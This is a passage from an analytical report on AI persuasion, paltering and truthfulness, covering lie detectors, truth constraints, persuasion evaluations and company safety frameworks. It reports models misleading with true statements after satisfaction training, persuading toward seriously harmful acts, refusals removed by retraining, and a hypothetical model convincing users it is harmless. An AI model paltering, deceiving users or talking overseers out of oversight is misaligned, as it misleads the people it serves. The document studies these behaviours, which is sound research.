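Most tools for detecting deception are weak at catching deception that relies on true statements. Some researchers use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers have presented some probes as deception detectors when the training data in effect taught them to recognise lies. There is no reason to expect such a probe to react to a true statement that misleads. Text-based detectors also struggle with lies in a mostly true account. In *When lies are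 mostly truthful* (2025), a language model that had reportedly identified fabricated statements with 79% accuracy was only 56% accurate on statements in which people had embedded lies in a mostly truthful account. It classified 65% of the deceptive statements as truthful.

Asking a model directly how a message misleads is also unreliable. *RCMN* (2026) tested this on influential public messages, giving models only a claim and its context. The models could often infer how readers would probably interpret the message and what its author was trying to achieve, but they were considerably less reliable at identifying what made it misleading, especially when it misled by omission.

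One solution is to give the checker the missing information. The system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) retrieves other articles about the same events and works out which background, causes or consequences a news story has omitted. In one example, it leaned towards rating a story about protests as real based on the story alone. After retrieving coverage of the budget crisis, the stalled union negotiations and the later agreement, it rated the story fake. The same method could uncover the truth about the town hall clock if somebody had written about it in other months. But every text leaves out almost everything, so the checker also has to judge which omissions matter.

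### "Truthful AI" and the narrow standard

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes narrow truthfulness, which only requires a system to avoid stating falsehoods, from broad truthfulness. A broadly truthful system would also avoid misleading people with true statements, give clear and informative answers, and be open about the limits of its knowledge. Evans and colleagues wanted AI systems to be broadly truthful but proposed setting standards for the narrow kind, because the broad kind is too vague for developers to know what it requires or for others to enforce it fairly.

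Evans and colleagues also separate truthfulness from honesty. A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest one states only what it believes. Checking truthfulness means comparing statements with the world, but checking honesty means finding out what a model believes, which is still very difficult five years later. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute, both on models prompted to lie and on models that demonstrably believed the opposite of what they said. They concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. Evans and colleagues also worried about rewarding honesty alone. If a false statement is useful and the system may say only what it believes, training could teach it to believe the falsehood.

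Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such. They limit the standard to negligence because it would be unfair to punish every error when nobody knows everything that is true. A chatbot that makes up a bus timetable would be negligent, but one that repeats a timetable the company changed a minute ago would not. The standard would become stricter as systems improved.

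To counter paltering, they propose letting users ask follow-up questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. A user might ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, or whether a trusted third party would call the conversation misleading. If a user asked the model arguing about the clock whether it had left out anything important, the model would have to disclose that the clock is always slow, refuse to answer, or say something false. A refusal would look suspicious, and the narrow standard already forbids the falsehood.

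This is a clever solution, but it works only if the user is suspicious enough to ask. Most people in the bunking conversations had little reason to be suspicious, and many found the model's arguments strong. A service could instead ask the model the question automatically after each reply and show the user the answer. The 2026 experiments didn't try this, but it seems worth testing.

Since 2021, the technical part of the proposal has advanced further than the institutional part. Researchers can now check tens of thousands of claims automatically, and one commercial model, GPT-5.2, mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories even without a truth instruction. Evans and colleagues also proposed bodies that would certify systems before release and rule on complaints afterwards. Companies have published honesty rules and governments have started to write truth requirements, but a company usually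 decides for itself whether its model has broken its own rules.

### Four ways to build a constraint

A developer or deployer can put a truth constraint in the system prompt, train it into the model, have a second model check the claims, or require the model to cite sources. These methods differ in cost and in who can remove them.

| Method | Who can remove it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Whoever writes the prompt | Almost no money or delay; some refusals to argue the assigned side |
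| Post-training | The developer, or anyone able to retrain the model | Training and expert labelling; no extra delay per reply; possible refusals of legitimate requests |
| Separate fact-checking model | Whoever runs the service | Searches and extra computing for every reply; delay if it checks before the user reads |
| Required sources | Whoever writes the prompt or configures the service | Search costs and some delay; no answer where the model finds no source |

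A system prompt costs so little that labs can't justify omitting it on grounds of expense. In the third experiment, it also caused refusals mostly where they were desirable. The model failed to argue its assigned side in 14.8% of conversations when told to argue for a conspiracy theory, compared with 0.5% when told to argue against one. But a system prompt is also the easiest constraint to remove.

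Post-training is harder to undo, though not impossible, as FAR.AI's retraining of GPT-4o shows. Its effect also depends on what the training rewards. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) examined small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, the training raised paltering by 57.8%. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, one of the models claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% of the time after. The model had become less likely to report what was true, although it was not much worse at estimating it.

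The estimated damage from paltering to customers' choices also nearly doubled, and paltering overtook unverified claims as the most damaging tactic. Liang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that praises an investment fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. The exact figures are uncertain because another model judged which replies were misleading, and people often disagreed with each other about this. The models were also small and are now old. But the result suggests that a developer who wants truthful persuasion needs raters who know the facts, since satisfied customers may not realise what the model left out. Step-by-step reasoning is no substitute for such raters, since paltering increased when the researchers asked several commercial models to reason before answering.

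A deployer can't corrupt a separate fact-checking model by rewriting the persuader's instructions, because the checker doesn't receive them. The cost depends on the number of claims. Across their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues checked 95,707 claims from 2,724 conversations, or about 35 per conversation. With four or five replies per conversation, a live checker would have to look up around eight claims before each reply. Running the searches in parallel would save time, but each one would still cost money. The checker could instead send a correction after the user has read the reply, which avoids the delay but lets the false claim form the user's first impression.

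The checker's accuracy is a bigger problem. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that even models with reasoning and web search needed summaries from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, to check claims reliably. Newer models may need less help, but a checker will probably always do better on claims about the moon landings than on a rumour from this morning. The study's rating scale includes "half true" for statements that leave out important details, so developers can at least ask a checker to look for omissions.

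Requiring sources makes it harder for a model to invent evidence and easier for others to catch it when it does. It does little to prevent paltering. Every statement about the town hall clock could carry a link to the council's minutes, and the links might make the argument more convincing. Few people would follow them, judging by how rarely chatbot users click through to news sources. The requirement would probably be most useful to journalists and researchers, who could audit a service afterward.

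A careful deployer could combine all four. A developer worried about careless or dishonest deployers can rely only on the two that deployers don't control, which are post-training and checks on the developer's own servers. Post-training seems the better place to start because it adds no cost to each reply and works even when no one is monitoring the conversation.

### Objections

Many people's first objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. In the third experiment, a model trained by OpenAI, rather than a person, judged the claims during the conversation. It is uncomfortable to think of a few companies making such decisions for hundreds of millions of people. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture a truth standard and use it for propaganda or censorship, or that the standard could entrench today's mistakes. They recommend that standards target egregious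 falsehoods, that evaluators publish their reasoning and treat many of their rulings as provisional, and that developers be allowed to present evidence in their defence. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

These safeguards are more convincing for factual claims than for conclusions. People of any political view can check whether a clock was slow in December. Deciding whether the council is plotting takes judgement, and deciding whether a minimum wage is good policy also takes values. A constraint strong enough to stop paltering would have to assess conclusions, or at least decide which omitted facts matter, which would give the assessor much more power. So it may be right for governments and large platforms to enforce only the narrow standard of checking factual claims, even though it lets some misleading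 arguments through. Individual companies can set a stricter standard for their own products because their customers can leave.

A truth constraint can still apply to disputed questions. Economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, so Evans and colleagues would count a flat statement in either direction as overconfident and allow a cautious one. A model could also report what surveys of economists have found. Models might add caveats to every answer, and people might learn to ignore them. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems without excessive caveats, which would give developers a reason to limit them.

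Accurate persuasion is harder with breaking news, because few facts may be known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had a model debunk conspiracy theories within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with people who talked to the model about something else, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with people who read a list of the known facts. These effects are about half the size of those in the 2024 experiments on older theories.

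Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence and logic than it did in conversations about classic theories. It more often urged caution about the unknowns, asked open questions and pointed people to credible sources. The researchers were not testing a truth constraint, but the results suggest that a model can persuade people while admitting that nobody knows yet. The Trump conversations did not increase people's trust in the official explanation, which seems appropriate because there was hardly one to trust.

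Some conspiracy theories turn out to be true, and a constrained model might talk people out of those too. The 2024 debunking article includes a small test of this. As first published, it reported that 1.2% of participants had named an unambiguously true theory, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to argue against these theories as well, but Costello and colleagues found no sign that it lowered belief in them. Belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but the interval ran from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise, which is too wide to show whether belief rose or fell. The difference from the effect on other theories was statistically clear.

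But documents had confirmed those theories long before anyone trained the model. In the 1960s, a truthful chatbot would have correctly told people that there was no good public evidence for MK Ultra. No standard can make a model confirm a theory before the evidence is available. But it can require the model to distinguish theories that the evidence contradicts from those that merely lack support, and to state when officials are withholding records. An answer like that would have given people in the 1960s reason to stay suspicious rather than falsely reassuring them.

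A truth constraint can easily allow fiction and debate practice. A novelist's readers know the story is invented, and a student who asks for the best case against their own position knows the answer will be one-sided. Evans and colleagues would have the system say beforehand that it is about to tell a story. The notice should apply only to what people would naturally expect it to cover, so it would not excuse a false claim made a week later.

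Some falsehoods, such as white lies or lies that protect a whistleblower, are useful only if nobody recognises them. Evans and colleagues suggest that the system decline to answer in many of these cases. It would have to decline consistently so that the refusal reveals nothing. They would consider narrow exceptions for the rest, such as a court order that allows the police to use an untruthful system undercover.

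Advocacy is the hardest case. Lawyers and campaigners select favourable facts for a living, and a rule against all misleading selection could stop a model from doing much of their ordinary work. Most people accept this selectivity in a lawyer because they know whose side the lawyer is on. Participants in the bunking conversations did not know whose side the model was on. The consent form told them that some information might not be accurate, but they learned only afterwards that the model might have used false evidence. A sensible compromise would let models advocate with true claims as long as they disclose which side they have to argue for. The experiments don't show whether disclosure would make people more careful, though this would be fairly easy to test.

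A successful constraint could also make a model's remaining errors more harmful, because people who learn that it rarely says anything false will rely on it for more important decisions. Evans and colleagues reply that preventing many small harms could still outweigh a few large ones, and that people can take extra precautions when the stakes are high. That is a reasonable answer for honest mistakes, but it is less reassuring about paltering, because a model with a deserved reputation for accuracy would be an ideal tool for misleading people with true statements.

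## Persuasion evaluations: what they measure and how reliable they are

Persuasion evaluations measure either a model's propensity, which is how often it attempts persuasion or manipulation of a given kind, or its efficacy, which is how much those attempts change what people believe or do. The two need separate tests because a model may agree to argue for anything but do it badly, or argue very well but refuse almost every harmful request. An average change in belief depends on both. For example, the truth constraint made GPT-4o argue less well for conspiracy theories and also comply less often.

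The two kinds of test also inform different decisions. Propensity tests show whether post-training has taught a model to refuse, so a bad result is a reason to delay the release and train the model further. Efficacy tests show how much harm could follow if the refusals fail, which matters most when a developer is deciding who should have access or whether to publish the model's parameters. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes both kinds of test, but the company relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near its capability threshold for harmful manipulation.

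### Counting attempts

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a paper from FAR.AI, introduced the best-known test of propensity, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. The model being tested receives a system prompt telling it to persuade a user of some statement. GPT-4o plays the user in place of a human participant, and its belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. A second copy of GPT-4o reads the conversation and decides whether the tested model's latest message is an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals. Conversations last three rounds, though the main results come from the first.

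The test covers 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial questions, conspiracy theories, statements that would undermine human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers seriously harmful, such as violence and human trafficking.

In 2025 tests, every model tried to persuade on all the harmless topics, and most did so on nearly all the controversial topics and conspiracy theories. The models differed much more on seriously harmful acts. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 topics, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 30 each, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost all of them. GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with the same acts. OpenAI's training against helping users commit crimes had not carried over to persuading other people to commit them.

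These models are old, and the results prompted some changes. Google started work on the problem soon after Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported it, according to their 2025 paper, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. By August 2025, willingness to persuade on extreme topics was more than 50 percentage points lower in the latest version of Gemini 2.5 than in earlier versions.

A low attempt rate applies only to the model as its developer released it. GPT-4o refused between 9% and 39% of requests across five kinds of serious harm, but only 0% to 2% after FAR.AI retrained it.

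The judging model is fairly reliable at its simple task. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.66 overall and 0.55 on the seriously harmful topics. GPT-4o's attempt rate on those topics varied between 56% and 74% depending on which models served as judge and listener. These results still support the conclusion that GPT-4o usually tried to persuade, but a difference of ten percentage points between two models may mean very little.

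The judge was much worse at grading how hard a model was trying to persuade. On a 100-level scale, it picked the right level about 2% of the time, so Kowal and colleagues settled for a yes or no answer. As a result, the test counts honest and manipulative arguments the same way. That is reasonable for violence, where any attempt to persuade people toward it is bad. On controversial questions, a high score is not obviously a problem, since a student preparing for a debate wants a model that will argue either side.

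The test also measures only whether a model obeys an open instruction. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that built a user's trust over time to mislead them would be a different danger and need a different test.

### Measuring success with people

The largest published study of manipulation by a language model is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

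Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- In the explicit-steering condition, Gemini had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- In the non-explicit condition, it had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
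- In the control condition, participants read information cards instead of talking with a model.

The cards were also one-sided, so the study measures how much a conversation with Gemini adds to reading a short one-sided text. This is a harder comparison than one with no persuasion.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a person moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale they already leaned towards. They counted it as flipped if the person crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured. They then asked people to act. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to consult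 an adviser or trade some of the bonus for a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants were told afterwards.

They reported the results as odds ratios. In the policy studies, 232 of 508 people in the non-explicit condition flipped, so the odds of flipping were 232 to 276, or 0.84. Among card readers, 174 of 553 flipped, for odds of 0.46. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean that talking with Gemini had the same effect as reading the cards. Odds ratios can make an effect seem larger than it is. In percentages, this is a rise from 31% to 46%.

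| Outcome (explicit / non-explicit steering) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition or request for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Participants' beliefs changed more than their behaviour. The clearest monetary effect was in finance, where 62% of people in the explicit condition staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. This difference is hard to interpret because the measure counted anyone who backed the strategy they had settled on, even if Gemini favoured a different one. Some people may just have felt surer of their own choice after discussing it. The effects on donations and supplement purchases were small enough to be due to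 chance.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. They note that differences between the cards could explain part of this, and their raw counts suggest that the cards explain most of it for strengthened beliefs. The finance cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of eligible readers, while the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, did so for 58%. Under explicit steering, Gemini strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), and its advantage over the cards was larger in finance only because the finance cards were weak. Flipped beliefs support the original ranking, since Gemini flipped 65% of eligible people in finance and 55% in health.

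### Why manipulative tactics did not predict success

The researchers also measured propensity, using a judging model to look for eight manipulative cues in Gemini's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. They counted cues only in the policy conversations because they had checked the judging model only on those.

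Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But none of the four outcomes in the policy studies differed significantly between the two conditions, so more frequent manipulation did not clearly make Gemini more persuasive.

People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or encouraged doubt about other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Gemini may, for instance, have appealed to guilt mostly when people were already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

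The overall result makes sense if models persuade mainly with facts and evidence, since none of the eight cues covers invented statistics or paltering. Training away all eight cues would reduce one kind of process harm, which is worth doing for its own sake, but would probably not make the model much less persuasive.

### What sample size does to a reassuring result

Google had used an earlier form of this evaluation on Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it in November 2025. According to Google's safety report, 421 UK participants talked with a model that was told to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 others read cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models' effects on people, so it reported that it "did not see evidence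 that this increase translates into greater manipulative efficacy".

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) interpret the same chart differently in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They note that the average odds of belief change roughly doubled from one model to the next, but some error bars covered almost the whole chart. They think the most likely explanation is that the new model was more persuasive and the study was too small to show it.

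The two statements are compatible. Google's data did not establish an increase, and they did not rule out a large one either.

The later DeepMind study published its raw counts, which make it possible to work out how much sample size matters. The uncertainty in an odds ratio depends on four numbers: the people who changed and did not change in the first group (*a* and *b*), and the same for the second group (*c* and *d*). The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

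√(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

The smallest group contributes most to this sum. For the policy flips above, the four counts are 232, 276, 174 and 379. They give a standard error of 0.128 for the log odds ratio, and a 95% interval of 1.43 to 2.35 around the odds ratio of 1.83.

If the study had been the size of the one in the safety report, it would have had 421 people in conversation and 189 card readers. Only people who start out disagreeing with the model can flip, and in the policy studies a little under half of participants started out disagreeing. That would leave about 179 people in conversation and 86 card readers. At the same flip rates, only about 27 card readers would flip. The interval would widen to between 1.06 and 3.15, so the study could barely show that the model persuaded more people than the cards did.

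Comparing two models is harder still, because both estimates are uncertain. The table below assumes that the older model's odds ratio is 1.83, that the new model's is twice that, and that each model has its own control group in the same proportion as in Google's study.

| Participants per model | 95% interval around an estimated doubling | Chance of detecting a real doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 305 | 0.67 to 5.9 | 24% |
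| 610 | 0.93 to 4.3 | 42% |
| 1,220 | 1.16 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 2,440 | 1.36 to 2.9 | 94% |

With 610 people per model, the test would miss a real doubling more than half the time. This calculation is illustrative and does not reconstruct Google's analysis. Most of the noise comes from the small control groups. Comparing both models with the same group of card readers would cancel that noise and raise the chance of detecting a doubling at 610 people per model to about 90%.

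A developer that wants to claim a new model is no more persuasive than earlier ones should decide beforehand how large an increase would matter, and recruit enough people to rule out an increase of that size. This is affordable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, and paying a few thousand online participants costs very little compared with training a leading model.

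Google's threshold concerns severe harm, and the company says the results were not close to the level that would trigger an alert. Even if the effect were twice as large, it might still be small. But the report gives no number for the alert level, so outsiders can't check whether the upper end of the interval stayed below it.

### Simulated listeners

Several recent papers suggest that language models are poor substitutes for people in persuasion studies. Researchers have a reason to try them, because human studies may need thousands of participants for each model.

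*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested a deliberately crude persuader that only repeated that a claim was true, or that it was false. This repeater shifted an ordinary simulated listener's beliefs more than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the listener's belief hardly changed when GPT-5 argued with it, but jumped from 3% to 92% when the repeater asserted the opposite view. Among six persuaders, the repeater ranked second with one kind of simulated listener and first with another, ahead of several leading models.

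They then built a listener that tracks a small network of related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. With this listener, the repeater came last, as it should. That is promising, but there is still little evidence that the new listener resembles people. It scored about as well as real participants for human-likeness, but another language model gave the scores. Its final beliefs matched those of actual people only slightly better than the ordinary simulated listeners' did.

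The accuracy of simulations also depends on the listener's initial opinions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated participants matched human changes of belief only when they were given realistic initial opinions, and that the match grew steadily worse as those opinions became less realistic.

These problems matter less for tests of propensity such as the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which doesn't measure whether the listener is convinced. But the listener still affects what the persuader does. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, Gemini's rate of manipulative cues under explicit steering was 64.5% with simulated participants and 30.3% with real ones. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, since the researchers could give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would read its replies.

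### Judges that disagree about hard cases

Automated judges have a similar weakness. Akbulut and colleagues tested a judge that detects manipulative cues on clear examples labelled by outside experts, and it was right 95% of the time. On a second set made up mostly of borderline cases, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

Part of the problem is that people don't agree on what counts as, say, an appeal to guilt. In a small follow-up, experts agreed with the judge slightly more than with ordinary raters, but agreement was close to chance in both cases. A cue rate of 30.3% is therefore less precise than it looks, because it depends on the judge's threshold, which experts would set differently. Such rates are more useful for comparing conditions scored by the same judge than for measuring how manipulative a model is in absolute terms.

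### Scores that do not carry over

Even a well-run test may reveal little about other situations. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to office tasks, and ranked the models in each setting by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the order was always the same and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated.

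In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published automated persuasion tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, came first on two tests and last on another. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between tests was 0.25, mostly because the smallest models tended to score poorly. Among the five most advanced models, which safety rules mainly concern, the correlation was zero.

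Changing the judge made little difference in two of the three tests that included this check, so the disagreement seems to come mostly from the tasks. Refusals explain part of the disagreement. In one test, models had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it argued as instructed, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

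A low persuasion score in a safety report can mean that the model persuades badly or that it declined to try, and only the first would reassure someone worried about retrained copies of the model. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, including indirect ones such as correcting the claim. They also point out that developers, unlike outside researchers, can measure persuasive ability directly by testing a model before its final safety training.

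Results also vary between countries. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US showed significant differences. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less. Google based its efficacy result for Gemini 3 Pro only on people in the UK, then released the model to users in many countries.

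Laboratory results may also not hold in ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared outside them, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to these models for some time. But the absence of visible effects is weak evidence that the models are harmless, because people outside the companies would have difficulty seeing successful persuasion in private conversations. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that people understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. That seems right, because researchers have to infer a change of mind from what someone reports, which is less reliable than checking a proof.

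### Topics that nobody can test on people

Efficacy is hardest to measure on the most dangerous topics. No ethics board should approve an experiment to measure how many people a chatbot can recruit to a terrorist group. Akbulut and colleagues had participants choose between imaginary supplements because, they say, causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. Even persuasion about deeply held personal beliefs is difficult to test ethically. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to do it, and that it tests safeguards on subjects such as terrorism separately.

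For extreme topics, developers therefore have to rely on propensity tests, and the results depend heavily on how the tester asks. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including radicalisation and threats to democracy, and Google reports that few of the replies were overtly harmful. Kowal and colleagues later found that the same model complied with almost all their requests to persuade people towards serious harm. Both results could be accurate if the first test included few direct instructions to persuade.

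Kowal and colleagues argue that even a small success rate on such topics could do great damage, and that success is plausible because models have changed people's minds about vaccines, elections and conspiracy theories. The first point is a good reason to require refusals without waiting for proof that the persuasion works. The second is harder to assess, because it assumes that success on one subject carries over to another, and DeepMind's results suggest that it often doesn't. Researchers could get slightly better evidence by measuring how well a model talks people out of extreme views, which an ethics board might approve. But the conspiracy experiments, which found similar effects in both directions, tested only people who were unsure, so their results may not apply to topics like murder, where very few people are unsure.

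## Company rules on persuasion

A persuasion evaluation changes nothing unless the company has rules for acting on the result. AI companies put those rules in three kinds of document. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a company tracks and what it will do when a model reaches them. Behaviour rules, which staff use to guide post-training, describe how the company wants its models to act. Usage policies set rules that customers must follow.

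| Document | What a company can prevent with it | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The release of a model that crosses a danger threshold, at least until safeguards are ready | Harm from models below the threshold, or from capabilities the company doesn't track |
| Behaviour rules | Misleading replies that training has taught the model to refuse | Replies that the rules let customers ask for; failures of training; misuse of retrained copies |
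| Usage policy | Further misuse by a customer whom the company has caught | Harm done before the company catches the customer; anything the company does itself |

Only a safety framework deals with a model's ability to persuade. Behaviour rules change what a model will do, and a usage policy deters misuse after release because customers who break it risk losing their accounts. It therefore matters which document a company relies on to limit persuasion, and OpenAI and Google made opposite choices in 2025.

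### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI's worry was that a model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost, so it graded models by comparing them with human persuaders:

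- **Low:** about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** about as persuasive as typical human work, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

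OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and had to stop developing one that still scored critical. The company also planned to test versions that it had retrained for misuse and stripped of safeguards, which is the right way to find out what a model could do if someone misused it.

Today's best models would probably score above medium. They have out-persuaded human experts in typed conversation, and the medium level only required matching a typical person. It is much harder to say whether they would reach the high level, because the 2023 document contains no test for a country-wide change agent, and OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative. The old rule would have required OpenAI to give its new models a persuasion score and defend it, though it might not have blocked any release.

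In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company kept biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. It said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its published behaviour rules), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

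OpenAI gave its reasons in the framework, in a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. As examples of its own contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops standards for showing where content came from, and its support for state laws on content provenance in Florida and California. It added that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm.

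The first reason is only partly convincing. Provenance labels may help people recognise a fake photograph, but they do little for someone talking to a chatbot, who already knows that a machine wrote the replies.

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. Mowshowitz concludes that it must be the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts part of the logic, since a company has less need to prepare for a harm that people can notice and repair. The UK experiments also give OpenAI some support, since most of the change in opinion faded within a month. But a voter whose opinion changes back after an election can't change their vote.

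Mowshowitz himself objects that successful persuasion can stop people from wanting to repair the damage. A model at the old critical level could presumably convince its users that it was harmless. No published experiment has shown persuasion close to that level, but OpenAI wrote the framework to prepare for capabilities before they arrive.

OpenAI's new framework lists research categories for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). OpenAI could have put persuasion on this list and continued to work on a threshold. This seems a stronger criticism than any claim that current models are already too persuasive to release.

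Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, said persuasion might be far more dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading a risk just as their systems approached it.

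Radsch's point fits the finding that some people are more than twice as persuadable as others. An average effect can look tolerable even when a minority is seriously harmed. But the conspiracy experiments provide little evidence about the groups Radsch had in mind, because the participants were all American adults.

A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn on condition of anonymity, defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a chemical or biological attack. He is right that the risk is hard to evaluate, but Google tests for it anyway, and the difficulty is a better reason to set a cautious threshold than to set none.

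When OpenAI dropped the old threshold in April, it removed a test before release and replaced it mostly with existing measures. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the ban on targeted political manipulation among the top-level rules of the February 2025 version, and OpenAI described its misuse investigations as ongoing.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months later, Google DeepMind added the kind of threshold that OpenAI had removed. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations that Google has identified, and if severe additional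 harm could reasonably result.

If a model reached the level, Google could still release it, but only after a safety case review, a detailed analysis showing how the company had reduced the risk to a manageable level. For manipulation, the safeguards might include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, or limiting who has access. Google's own staff would decide whether the case was good enough.

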